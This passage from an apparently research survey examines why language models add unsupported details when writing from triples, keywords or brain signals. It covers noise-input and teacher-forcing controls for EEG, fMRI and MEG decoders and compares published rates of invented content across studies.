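| EventNarrative | He and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GraphNarrative | He and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| GraphNarrative | Shi and colleagues | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| WebNLG | He and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The two counts for GraphNarrative differ by almost a factor of two. The WebNLG row is also surprising, because He and colleagues found almost as many additions there as in GraphNarrative. Human writers composed the WebNLG texts from the triples, and both Priyanka and colleagues and Shi and colleagues treat the collection as nearly free of additions. Either WebNLG contains more additions than its reputation suggests, or He and colleagues' annotators counted rewordings that other people would accept. The figures support the claim that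 texts often contain information missing from their graphs, but they are too unstable to rank the collections.

Texts in smaller benchmarks can have the same fault. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant described as "reasonably priced" when the data contain no price.

A model trained on such pairs learns to elaborate because training rewards it for predicting the whole text, including the parts that the graph doesn't support. Suppose 80% of the training texts about medal winners give a year that is missing from the graph. If the model adds a year with probability p, its average penalty for this choice is

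−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.8. A model that never added a year would incur an infinite penalty. Training therefore teaches the model to write a year about as often as the texts do. Since the graph doesn't show which year, the model has to choose a plausible one, as it does with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same model, T5-large, on two versions of GraphNarrative. For the second version, software trimmed any text at the beginning or end of a sentence that had no connection to the graph. Annotators checked both models' outputs for 100 graphs. With trimming, the average number of unsupported entities fell from 1.64 to 0.26, and the average number of unsupported relations fell from 1.36 to 0.30. Given only the fact that Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, the first model wrote that he "died in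 Brisbane, Queensland, aged 79", while the second wrote only that he died in Brisbane. The models differed only in their training texts, so the untrimmed text must have caused most of the first model's additions.

Other evidence is less direct. Mousavi, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph*, randomly inserted, deleted and replaced triples in WebNLG before training. At a noise level of 50%, the models' word overlap with the reference texts fell from 44.6 to 41.6. But training on inserted triples leads a model to omit content rather than add it, and word overlap doesn't distinguish omissions from additions.

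Mahapatra and Garain found that outputs became less consistent on test items whose reference texts diverged further from the data. They say the consistency scores compare the output mainly with the reference text, so some of the decline may come from the references rather than the models. Larger models coped better with divergent references in this study, but their earlier paper, *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024), found that smaller models did.

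Faulty pairs can't be the whole explanation, because Priyanka and colleagues found elaborations in the output of a general-purpose model that they had prompted but not trained on any of these collections. Kalai and colleagues describe incentives for guessing, which would affect such a model too.

### The objection from grammar

The rule that every claim must follow from the input may be impossible to obey, because English grammar requires choices that keywords don't settle. A writer has to turn "win" into "wins", "won" or "will win", and "medal" into "a medal", "the medal" or "medals". "The president" suggests that there is only one and that the reader knows what that person is president of. "He" and "she" specify a gender, and "they" may suggest several people.

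A writer who made none of these choices would produce something like "One or more people win, won or will win one or more medals, and one or more people later serve, served or will serve as president of something." Even this is accurate only if the source didn't contain the word "never". Allowing for that possibility leaves a claim that people either won medals or didn't, which is true regardless of the source. Van Deemter has a category for such empty outputs, with the example "x is Italian or not". A strictly faithful writer could still report the cues by writing "The decoded words were win, medal, later, serve and president", which is accurate but only repeats the input.

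Triples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The triple in the example records a person's membership in a group but doesn't specify whether it is current, so "is a member" and "was a member" both add information that the triple doesn't contain.

Some of these choices reflect the language more than the message. Mandarin verbs have no tense, and Finnish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". A Finnish sentence could leave the winner's gender open where an ordinary English one would specify it. It would be odd to call the English writer dishonest for using a gendered pronoun, which suggests a more lenient rule.

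### Grammar, but no new facts

The simplest compromise is to allow what the grammar requires but forbid any new entity, quantity, time or relation. This rule would exclude "gold", "1948" and "of the rowing club" from the example and allow the past tense. Annotators already do something similar when they count unsupported entities and relations.

Even grammar can add unsupported content, because it expresses quantities, times and relations. The past tense places a win before now, the singular suggests one medal, and "of" can imply that somebody is president of a club. A developer could allow tense but not dates, and "a medal" but not "three medals". This convention would settle many cases, but a wrong tense can still matter, since "I took my medicine" and "I will take my medicine" call for different responses from a carer.

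Rewordings are harder, because they can change a relation without adding an entity. Priyanka and colleagues list "official language" for the relation "language", which narrows it, and "county seat" for "largest city", which replaces it. The largest city is often the county seat, so the second rewording will often be true.

Their instructions to the models that check for unsupported facts show how small the difference between supported and unsupported content can be. One triple gives the United States as the country of the book *A Loyal Character Dancer*, and the sample text describes the book as "published in English in the United States". The instructions reject "published in English" as unsupported. They leave open whether "published in the United States" would be acceptable, although the triple doesn't specify how the book is connected to the country.

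### Vague wording

A writer can also choose words that cover all the likely possibilities: "At some point, a member of the rowing club won a medal and later became president of an organization." This sentence doesn't specify the year, the metal or which organization the member led. But vague words have unclear limits, as the warm day example shows, and readers tend to supply the missing details. Some would still assume that the winner led the rowing club, since it is the only specific organization mentioned.

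Vagueness also makes a sentence less useful. "I have a question for an employee about a date at the theater" would fit the keywords of the woman who wanted to ask about a ticket, but the employee still wouldn't know what she wanted to ask.

### Inferences that a reader would make anyway

The most permissive rule lets the writer use common sense. If E is the evidence, B is the background knowledge that readers share and T is the text, the strict and permissive rules are:

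- Strict: E entails T.
- Permissive: E and B together entail T.

The permissive rule would let a writer call a medal winner "someone who competed". The rule is hard to apply because the writer must decide what belongs in B. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) lists details that a language model added when describing invented people. One woman had a child and worked in the city of Ugolaver, and the model placed her there "with her child". The researchers objected that the child might be old enough to live elsewhere. Another had been Sultan of the Deep and had replaced her mother, and the model wrote that she replaced her mother as Sultan. Many readers would draw that conclusion, but the researchers counted it as a hallucination. Like "president of the rowing club", the sentence joins two supported facts with an unsupported relation.

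Since common sense is rarely certain, a looser version accepts an addition if it is likely enough:

P(T | E, B) ≥ t

Van Deemter asks whether highly probable additions are hallucinations and leaves the question open. Under this rule, the answer depends on the threshold t. With odds of four to one, "gold" has a probability of 0.8, so it passes if t is 0.75 and fails if t is 0.9. Errors also accumulate. If a text contains ten independent additions, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. In practice, the probability would usually come from the language model, whose confidence is unreliable here.

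Another approach is to ignore additions that nobody could prove wrong. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a customer would struggle to disprove them in court. Van Deemter points out that this tests whether a claim is true rather than whether it follows from the input. The approach suits advertisements better than communication aids, because an aid that added this phrase might express an opinion its user does not hold.

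When a writer states an inference as fact, readers can't tell that it was inferred, even if they would have made the same inference themselves. Someone who reads that a rowing club member won a medal and later served as president may guess that the office was in the club, but can still ask. If the sentence says "president of the rowing club", the reader has no reason to ask. A writer can therefore leave most such inferences to the reader and include only those needed for a readable sentence.

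## The case for testing first whether the input matters

The disagreement over what a model may add assumes that the cues influenced the sentence. This needs checking when the input is noisy, because a language model can write fluently from an input that contains no information. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a decoder that received an EEG recording of someone reading a review, which called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. The decoder wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Another copy of the decoder, which received only random numbers, wrote that "he" had studied at the University of Virginia. Both sentences are specific and believable but unrelated to the film.

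A person who saw only the first sentence could not tell that the recording had contributed nothing to it. On this view, researchers should find out what a model writes without usable cues before they debate whether its additions are acceptable. If the model scores just as well without those cues, the score is not evidence that any part of the sentence came from the input.

### How teacher forcing hides an empty input

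Earlier tests of EEG decoders made this problem hard to see. A language model writes one word at a time, basing each on the words before it. During training, the model is usually given the correct previous words, even where it would have chosen others. This technique, *teacher forcing*, speeds up learning. But if a test also uses it, the model receives most of the correct sentence along with the EEG signal.

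Suppose the source sentence is "She won a medal and later served as president" and the input is pure noise. Without correction, the model might write "He was born in Ohio", which matches none of the source's words. Under teacher forcing, the program replaces "He" with "She" and has the model predict the next word. After "She won a", the model may well predict "medal". After "and later served", it will almost certainly predict "as", and then "president" is a reasonable guess. Three of the nine words then count as correctly decoded, although the input contained no information.

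For the film review, the EEG and noise versions of the decoder produced exactly the same output under teacher forcing: "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The output isn't a sentence because the model chose each word to follow the review's words, not its own. It still gets credit for "good", "but", "is it" and "one".

Jo and colleagues measured the effect of teacher forcing with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of single words in the output that also occur in the source. Teacher forcing multiplied the EEG decoders' scores by 2.6 to 4.5 across three language models and two sets of reading tasks. A real user would not get this improvement, because nobody can supply the correct previous words for a sentence that is still unknown.

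### Crossing EEG with noise

Even without teacher forcing, a decoder may score above zero without using the EEG. To check for this, Jo and colleagues rebuilt an existing decoder using the same public reading data as Brain-CLIPLM, and kept the test sentences out of training. They trained one copy on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both kinds of input. The table shows BLEU-1 scores for two of the language models, BART and T5, on one set of reading tasks.

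| Trained on | Tested on | BART | T5 | BART, teacher forcing | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 43.50 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 43.53 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 43.47 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 43.63 |

A copy trained on noise can learn only what the texts in the collection are like. With BART, that was enough to score slightly higher than the copy trained on EEG. The T5 results are less clear. T5 trained and tested on EEG scored 1.1 points higher here, and 0.5 points higher on the other set of tasks, than T5 trained and tested on noise. Jo and colleagues give no margins of error, so these differences could reflect some real signal or chance. Either way, the sentences were so poor that correcting the output of either model would have taken more word changes than the source had words.

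A journal version of the noise study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. In the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, whose first author also worked on the noise study, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) report that the journal version again found comparable scores for EEG and noise. They conclude that overlap with the true text cannot by itself show that the brain signal contributed. They also describe a separate shortcut, which removing teacher forcing does not prevent. If several people read the same sentences, a decoder can be tested on a new person but with text it saw in training.

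### Whether the recordings are to blame

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise on these reading data. They attribute this to the recordings rather than to EEG itself. One person's EEG drifts from day to day, and no one in the data read the same sentence on different days, so a model has little chance to learn which part of the signal belongs to the sentence.

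Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded two people over eight days. The participants read Chinese sentences word by word and then silently recalled them, some sentences 4 times and others 16 times. Zhang and colleagues also made the task easier by having the model produce a vector for the sentence's meaning instead of writing the sentence. The score was the correlation between this vector and the true sentence's vector. The decoder that Jo and colleagues had tested with BART scored 0.149 with EEG and 0.060 with noise. The best model scored 0.171 with EEG and 0.065 with noise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repetitions with new sentences, the decoder from Jo and colleagues fell to 0.060, the same as its earlier score with noise.

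This is some evidence that EEG carries information about language, but the baseline is questionable. Each of the eight models has the same noise score, at the reported precision, on the new Chinese recordings as on the old English ones. Separate runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused the old scores. If so, part of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of recordings.

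The result also concerns sentences that the model had already seen in training, in other sessions. Adding training sentences that were not in the test set brought no further gain. When the models had to write text, the repeated recordings barely helped. The first decoder scored 14.36 on BLEU-1 with EEG and 14.18 with noise, so almost none of the information in the vectors showed up in the written sentences.

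### Blank brain scans

The same failure can occur with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) connected scans of people listening to stories to an unmodified small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Their system uses the scan and a few preceding words to predict one word for every two seconds of scanning. It picked the correct next word from 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

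Suvakovic and colleagues then replaced all the scan data with zeros, and the system still succeeded about 43% of the time. When they removed the previous words instead, accuracy fell to about zero. The system was predicting the next word from the previous ones, as any language model does. They had tried to prevent this by hiding half of the prompt's words during training, but the model learned to predict from the other half.

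The scan slightly lowered the score, which the researchers take as a sign that it influenced the output without improving it. A test therefore has to show that the real input makes the output better, not just different. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 35 items, so it could have missed a small benefit from the scans.

### Noise that misleads

In *MindAlign* (Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida, 2026), the real input improved the output. Five people silently described photographs in Japanese inside a scanner, and the system wrote a description from both the scan and the photograph. The photograph alone reveals a great deal, so the control kept it and replaced only the scan with noise. Descriptions written with the real scans scored higher for all five people, by 0.017 to 0.044 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which a perfect match scores 1.

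Liu and colleagues argue that the model ignores a noisy scan and relies on the photograph, so the gap shows what the brain adds. Their sample outputs don't fit this explanation. For a photograph of a yellow-and-black bird, the noise versions described sofas, a television, a cat on a keyboard and a laptop. For one of a baseball catcher, a noise version described a sea bream in front of a campsite. An unmodified picture model given only the photographs correctly mentioned the bird and the catcher.

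The noise apparently overrode the photograph. The system had trained only on real scans, so it processed the random numbers as a scan of someone thinking about something else. The gap therefore combines the benefit of a real scan with the harm done by the noise. Liu and colleagues could separate the two by training another copy on photographs with noise in place of the scans, as Jo and colleagues did with EEG. That copy would learn to rely on the photograph, so its score would be a fairer baseline.

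### What a model falls back on

Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MindVoice*, reconstructed speech from brain recordings of people listening to stories. The system predicts the words and the sound of the voice separately, then passes both to a speech generator. When noise replaced recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the semantic score fell from 0.441 to 0.110, on a scale where unrelated sentences score about zero. The predicted speech quality fell only from 4.35 to 3.98. A listener would have heard a clear voice in both cases, but with noise as input the voice kept repeating a few short phrases.

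The fall in the semantic score is much larger than any in the EEG studies and shows that the recordings mattered. Some of it may reflect recognition of familiar text, because this test allowed the same sentence in training and testing. With no shared sentences, real MEG scored 0.324, still well above the noise figure, and EEG scored 0.120. Bao and colleagues report no noise runs under this stricter split, so it is hard to say whether the EEG result is better than noise would produce.

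They also sorted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into those the system recovered, missed and invented. The invented words tended to be common and generic, and poor reconstructions often contained very common ones. The missed words were rarer than the recovered ones. The system also tended to lengthen short sentences and shorten long ones.

A decoder given the EEG of people listening to *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* produced "Thank you very much" for a sentence in which Alice wishes her cat Dinah were with her. Such phrases are a warning sign if they recur across many outputs, but one instance proves little because people often say "Thank you very much."

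### Measuring dependence word by word

All these controls compare average scores over many sentences. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, instead estimate how far each word depends on the input. They work on sign-language translation, where the input is a video of someone signing. For each word in the output, they run the model with the true video, with no video, and with a video of something else, keeping the earlier words the same. Their main comparison is

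margin = log p(word | true video) − log max[p(word | no video), p(word | wrong video)]

If the model gives "medal" a probability of 0.8 with the true video and at most 0.1 without it, the margin is log 8, or about 2.1. If "as" has a probability of 0.95 with the video and 0.90 without it, the margin is about 0.05, so the video barely affected the prediction. Hamidullah and colleagues combine these margins with measures of how much the model's internal state changes when they remove the video. They score a whole sentence by averaging over the tenth of its words that depend least on the video.

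They then tested whether low scores identify sentences with unsupported content. Each figure below is the chance that a sentence with such content is rated more suspicious than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For two models trained with glosses (written labels for individual signs), the video-based score reached 0.80 and 0.83, while the best measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.73 and 0.64. For two models trained without glosses, the video-based score was no better than uncertainty alone. Combining the two worked best for all four models.

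The models without glosses also relied less on the video. When Hamidullah and colleagues forced one of them to begin with the German for "from the", it ignored the signing and continued with a plausible forecast about rain or snow easing in the Alps. A model trained with glosses recovered from the same wrong opening and came closer to what the signer had said.

The method could be applied to keywords by removing or swapping them, but it would miss some errors. In "president of the rowing club", the words "president", "rowing" and "club" would all depend strongly on the cues. The word "of" introduces the unsupported claim, but it would have a small margin, like most prepositions, because it often follows "president" anyway.

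### A general test and its limits

For any of these systems, the basic calculation takes the score S with real cues and subtracts the score with random ones. A third run with perfect cues shows how much improvement was possible:

share of possible gain = [S(real) − S(random)] / [S(perfect) − S(random)]

The share is about 70% for Brain-CLIPLM, whose developers ran all three versions. The ceiling also helps locate a fault. If perfect cues give a high score and real ones a low score, the fault is in reading the signal. If even perfect cues give a low score, either the language model uses them poorly or the score is unsuitable.

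The random cues should resemble the real ones in everything except their connection to the source. Otherwise the model may fail only because the input looks strange, as seems to have happened in *MindAlign*. In 2015, *Brain-to-text* shifted the training recordings against their labels, so that the signals still looked like brain activity and every label kept its usual frequency. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* compares its decoder with one trained on signals scrambled in time. Yang, Duan and colleagues add that the language model and the information about word boundaries should stay the same in both runs.

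The choice of score also matters, because a model that ignores its input can match common words but can't identify the right sentence more often than chance. The survey cites a comparison in which each decoder's output was used to identify the true sentence among 24. The decoder with the highest BLEU-1, 11.90, identified it 4.17% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Another decoder had a BLEU-1 of only 8.98 but identified it 16.24% of the time.

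A positive result shows that some information from the input reaches the output, but not what kind of information it is or whether each claim in a sentence has support. A decoder for reading might pick up eye movements, which would not help someone who is only thinking of a sentence. A model that usually gets "medal" and "president" right from its keywords would easily beat the random-cue control even if it invented a year every time.

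A negative result also has limits, since one system may fail to use a signal that a better system could use in the same recordings.

### The reply from keyword-first systems

Developers of systems like Brain-CLIPLM can answer that their design makes this kind of testing much easier. Most of the decoders above pass the brain signal to the language model as long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers can replace these lists with noise but not with perfect ones, because nobody knows what a perfect EEG recording of a sentence would look like. The keywords that Yang and colleagues decode are readable, so anyone can compare them with the source and replace them with random or true ones.

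Replacing one cue at a time would also show where each detail comes from. In the rowing-club example, a researcher could keep the keywords and swap the retrieved sentence for one about a silver medal in 1972. If the output now has "silver" and "1972", those details came from the retrieved sentence. If "she" stays in the output through every change of keywords, examples and facts, it comes from the language prior. Repeating this over many inputs would measure how much of a typical sentence each source supplies.

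The reply is good for the writing stage, but swapping the keywords doesn't test the EEG network that chose them. That network might have learned which words are common and choose them regardless of the signal.

Readable keywords could also help the person whose thoughts the system is meant to express. Someone who can answer only yes or no could approve or reject five words before the model writes a sentence. She would still need to check the sentence, because the model could combine the approved words into something she didn't mean.

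## How often models add unsupported content

Published rates of unsupported content range from about 2% to more than 80%, but they come from different models and inputs and measure different things. Some are the share of outputs with at least one error, and others are the share of names in the output that are wrong. Researchers also differ in whether they compare the output with the cues or with the source.

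Three groups checked text that models wrote from complete data. Kasner and Dušek's *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics* (2024) tested small models of that time on weather data, sports results and other records. Priyanka and colleagues tested newer models on sets of one to seven triples, as did Wang, Devasier and Li in *What Gets Unmasked First?* (2026). Zou and colleagues instead compared restored news texts with the originals.

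| Study | What they counted | Compared with | Who checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasner and Dušek | Outputs with any error | Input data | Crowdworkers | 74–85% for open models, 60% for GPT-3.5 |
| Priyanka and colleagues | Outputs with an elaboration | Triples | Two of the researchers | 8.2% and 2.7% for two systems |
| Wang and colleagues | Outputs with a hallucination | Triples | Two English speakers | 2% and 4%, one figure per person |
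| Zou and colleagues | Names in the output that the original lacks | Source | Software | 2–93%, depending on what they deleted |
| Zou and colleagues | Outputs with an outright invention | Source | Four people | 7% |

### When the model has all the facts

Kasner and Dušek collected 500 test records about weather, phones, ice-hockey games, health statistics and Wikidata entries. GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters each wrote a text about every record without seeing any examples. One crowdworker per text marked passages that contradicted the data, could not be confirmed from the data, or had some other fault. The prompt stressed accuracy, but most texts contained at least one marked passage.

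Passages that could not be verified from the data are the closest match to elaboration. They appeared in 42% to 57% of the open models' texts and in 29% of GPT-3.5's. An example is "produced in Finland" in a text about a phone when the data list only its colors and screen size.

The kind of error depended on the input. Texts about Wikidata entries averaged 1.54 uncheckable passages and only 0.12 contradictions. These entries are short lists of properties, which are easy to copy correctly but leave a model plenty of room to add more. Weather records are long tables of numbers, and the texts about them averaged more than eight errors of all kinds. The models also tended to guess missing units, which is risky for a wind speed that might be in kilometers per hour or meters per second. Kasner and Dušek added the missing units before the main test.

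Newer models add much less unsupported content, at least when they describe a few triples. Priyanka and colleagues had two models describe the same 110 sets of triples. They trained the older one, T5-large, on WebNLG, and only prompted the other, Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters.

| Outputs with this fault, out of 110 | Nemotron-3-Ultra | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
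| Elaboration | 9 | 3 |
| Distortion (a wrong name, value or relation) | 0 | 10 |
| Either of these | 9 | 14 |
| At least one triple omitted | 1 | 11 |

The breakdown for T5-large covers only 13 of the 14 faulty outputs (3 plus 10). Overlap doesn't explain the missing one, because an output with both faults would be counted twice and make the sum larger than the total.

The two systems were unfaithful about equally often, and the difference between 9 and 14 could easily be due to chance. T5-large misspelled names, reversed relations and dropped facts, while Nemotron reproduced the facts correctly but sometimes added content they didn't support. Readers may find a plausible addition harder to notice than a misspelled name.

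The prompt may have encouraged some of Nemotron's additions. It forbids explanations and commentary but not new facts, and it includes an instruction to express relations "in the most natural way". Someone following that instruction could easily turn the relation "club" into "plays for". Wang and colleagues used a stricter prompt, which limits the output to one sentence and forbids any fact not in the triples. Their best system is a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in the easiest ones first. One rater found a hallucination in one of 50 outputs, and the other rater found hallucinations in two.

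This is weak evidence that the stricter prompt helps, because the model was different and Wang and colleagues had also trained it on WebNLG. The samples are also small, so 9 in 110 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and 2 in 50 with about 1% to 13%.

The counts for Nemotron and T5-large may also be too low. One researcher annotated all the outputs, and a second reviewed only the failures and any other outputs that a model judge had flagged. An elaboration that the first researcher and the judges all missed would not appear in the table.

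The improvement since 2024 is large, even allowing for these problems. The Wikidata texts averaged more than one uncheckable passage each, whereas about one in twelve of Nemotron's outputs contained an elaboration. Part of the difference arises because Nemotron was given three worked examples before each task and the older models were given none. The crowdworkers may also have applied a different standard from the researchers.

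### More facts, more chances to go wrong

Priyanka and colleagues used model judges to check the outputs for all 1,862 test inputs and found that errors became more common as the number of triples increased. One judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged 4.6% of T5-large's outputs unfaithful when the input had one triple and 30.9% when it had five. Nemotron's rate rose from 2.6% to 12.5%.

Some increase is inevitable, because a text with five facts has five chances to get one wrong. If each triple carried an independent risk of 2.6%, the chance of at least one error in five would be

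1 − (1 − 0.026)^5 = 12.3%

This is almost exactly Nemotron's actual rate, so its risk per triple seems to have stayed the same. For T5-large, the same calculation predicts 21.0%, but the actual rate was 30.9%, so its risk per triple rose as the input grew. T5-large also left out more triples. About 3% of its outputs were missing a triple when the input had one or two, compared with 27% when it had four or more.

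These figures mostly reflect distortions, because the judges flagged only one of the twelve outputs in which the researchers had found elaborations. Nobody has measured how elaboration grows over the same range.

*Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences* (Osuji, Mille and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from longer inputs. Models received between 8 and 69 triples about a city or a person, and two model judges scored 21 texts from each system on a scale of 1 to 7. The largest models scored worse on avoiding additions than on avoiding omissions. They also wrote longer texts, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 315 words and GPT-4.1 279, compared with a human writer's 191 for the same facts.

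The extra words aren't necessarily unsupported, since a model may be repeating itself. Osuji and colleagues do not report what share of the texts contained additions, and one of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had written some of the texts. Still, the result fits the pattern in Nemotron's errors. Large models rarely omit a fact they were given, and their remaining weakness is adding content that wasn't in the input.

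### Removing the input by degrees

Zou and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens as the input gets sparser, because they chose how much of each text to delete. They kept between 90% and 10% of the characters in BBC news texts, a share called the *retention rate*. Three of their deletion rules are especially useful here.

- **Word-frequency deletion** sorts words into common, middling and rare, according to how often they occur in general English. Each class loses words in proportion to its share of the text, and the program picks whole words at random within a class. Numerals and punctuation stay.
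- **Surprisal deletion** uses a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable each word or word fragment is from the text before it. A word's surprisal is the number of bits it carries in that context. The program deletes the most predictable words first, since a model should be able to guess them.
- **Word shortening** first removes spaces, then vowels, then the shortest words, and then the ends of long words.

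Gemini then restored the text, with instructions to preserve the meaning, add no new facts, and write about as much as the original contained. These instructions conflict when little of the text is left, because a model given a tenth of an article can hardly write a full-length one without adding facts.

The table gives the share of names and similar items in the restored text that do not match anything in the original.

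| Text kept | Word-frequency deletion | Surprisal deletion | Word shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| 30% | 15.8% | 30.0% | 55.1% |
| 10% | 23.7% | 53.8% | 87.8% |

Errors rise under every deletion rule as the input shrinks. Zou and colleagues also tried keeping only 5% of short excerpts, which left about 30 characters, or roughly five words, for a passage of up to 512 characters. With surprisal deletion, 74.8% of the names in the output were unsupported. The outputs were also 38% longer than the originals, so Gemini was writing new passages around the few words that were left.

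All these texts are passages, not single sentences. The articles used for word-frequency deletion and word shortening average about 40 names each, and the excerpts used for surprisal deletion average about eight. If a sentence had three names, and each was wrong independently of the others at the rates for word-frequency deletion, it would contain at least one wrong name roughly 12% of the time with 90% of the text kept, 35% with half kept, and 56% with a tenth kept.

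The rates also leave out correct guesses, because the output is checked against the source and not the cues. At 50% kept, word-frequency deletion left about 62 of every 100 names in place, and Gemini correctly restored about 12 of the other 38. The output contained about 72 correct names, because it omitted a few of those left in place. If 13.3% of the names in the output were wrong, it also contained about 11 wrong names. The 12 correct guesses and 11 wrong names make up about 28% of the names in the output, so a check against the cues would find about twice as much unsupported content as the check against the source. This estimate is rough, because a text can mention the same name several times.

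### Which words survive

The error rate depends on how text is removed as well as how much. With 50% of the text kept, word-frequency deletion led to 13.3% unsupported names, while removing every second character led to 78.7%. A reader can infer a lot about the rest of an article from half its words, but may not be able to tell where words begin and end from every second letter.

Missing names are hard to guess. Zou and colleagues say word-frequency deletion does so well at low retention rates because the names it keeps are whole words, so Gemini doesn't need to regenerate them.

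Word shortening reduces many names to fragments. Gemini can usually repair them when half the text is kept, but when only 10% is kept, the fragments could belong to almost anything. Gemini still tries to complete them, and nearly nine in ten names in its output are wrong. Word-frequency deletion did far better on the same articles with the same version of Gemini, because Gemini can more easily leave out a name that is missing than one that is damaged.

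The gap between word-frequency and surprisal deletion is harder to interpret. It is 30 points when 10% of the text is kept, but Zou and colleagues tested the two rules on different texts, with different prompts and different versions of Gemini. They also applied both rules to the same short excerpts and counted the names left intact before any restoration. Word-frequency deletion preserved more names than surprisal deletion when half the text was kept (66.2% against 55.8%), but fewer when 10% was kept (3.8% against 12.8%). Surviving names therefore can't explain the advantage of word-frequency deletion in short texts at the 10% rate. They may still help in full articles, where names recur and one surviving mention is enough.

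A fairer comparison is with LLMLingua-2, a program trained to keep the words that a later reader will need. Zou and colleagues ran it on the same excerpts as surprisal deletion, with the same prompt and version of Gemini. When 10% of the text was kept, the restored texts contained 30.7% of the original names, compared with 17.7% for surprisal deletion. The share of unsupported names was 47.8%, compared with 53.8%, so keeping the right words lowered it by 6 points rather than 30.

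Much of the remaining gap probably comes from output length, since a short text that mostly repeats the surviving words has little room for invented content. When the newer Gemini restored articles from the 10% that word-frequency deletion had kept, its texts were 19% of the original length, compared with 128% after surprisal deletion.

The prompt seems to have caused this difference in length. When Zou and colleagues gave the newer Gemini the same word-frequency remnants with the prompt they had used for surprisal deletion, it wrote texts of about the original length. They attribute the longer texts to the newer model, but that model had written short ones with the other prompt. For the longer texts, they report only similarity scores and not the share of unsupported names, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the deletion rule and how much from writing less.

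Wang and colleagues found that their diffusion model, trained on WebNLG, tended to place the full stop and the end of the text before it had filled in most of the content. The model then omitted facts if the space was too short, and repeated facts or made some up if the space was too long. Fixing the length in advance can therefore lead a model to add unsupported content even when it has every fact it needs.

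### Distortions and inventions

An unsupported name can be a distortion, such as "general Kennedy" for "general election", rather than an invention. To separate these cases, Zou and colleagues had four people compare 54 restored texts with the originals. Three were study authors and one was independent, and none knew which rule or retention rate had produced each text. They marked three to five listed facts from each original as preserved, distorted or missing, and noted whether the restored text contained a claim with no basis in the original.

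The annotators confirmed such inventions in 4 of the 54 texts, 3 of them at the lowest retention rate, 10%. If the texts were split evenly among the three retention rates, 3 of 18 texts had confirmed inventions at 10%, compared with 1 of 36 at the other two rates combined.

Distortions were much more common. The study tested two rules for deleting text. The first was a six-class variant of word-frequency deletion, and the second chose deletions that kept the similarity score high. With half the text kept, annotators judged 35% of facts distorted under the first rule and 29% under the second. With a tenth kept, the figures fell to 12% and 24%, because most of the facts were missing altogether. A sparser input can therefore lead to fewer false statements if the model writes less.

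Zou and colleagues gave the same task to two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to cover more rules and rates. Each model rated about 5,100 restored texts. Of the 54 texts from the human study, the models flagged 5 and 6, respectively, as containing an invention, close to the annotators' 4.

The two raters agreed fairly well on word-frequency deletion but much less on surprisal deletion. When 10% of the text was kept after word-frequency deletion, Claude found an invention in 6% of the restored texts and GPT-5.6 in 9%. For surprisal deletion at the same rate, Claude found one in 31% and GPT-5.6 in 69%. The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. A claim counted as distorted if it could be traced to a sentence in the original, and as invented if it could not. When a restored text shares little with the original except its topic, almost any claim could fit either category.

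The human study did not include surprisal deletion, so it can't settle which rater was right. When 10% of the text is kept, the safest conclusion is that between a third and two-thirds of these texts contain an invention. The raters agree that inventions are uncommon when at least 70% is kept, finding them in at most 4% of the texts for word-frequency deletion and at most 7% for surprisal deletion.

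### Keywords, examples and facts together

No published study appears to give a model keywords, example sentences and facts together and report how often it adds unsupported content. The most similar input is in *SYNAPSE* (2026), which describes a system that writes captions from EEG. The system's prompt combines keywords, common-sense constraints and guidelines for sentence structure. Yang and colleagues gave their model keywords and retrieved sentences but did not count its additions.

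Priyanka and colleagues counted additions when the cues were facts and retrieved examples, without keywords. Before each task, Nemotron received three sets of triples that resembled the new one, together with their texts. It produced 9 elaborations in 110 outputs. That rate is a plausible minimum for the combined task, because complete facts leave less to guess than keywords do.

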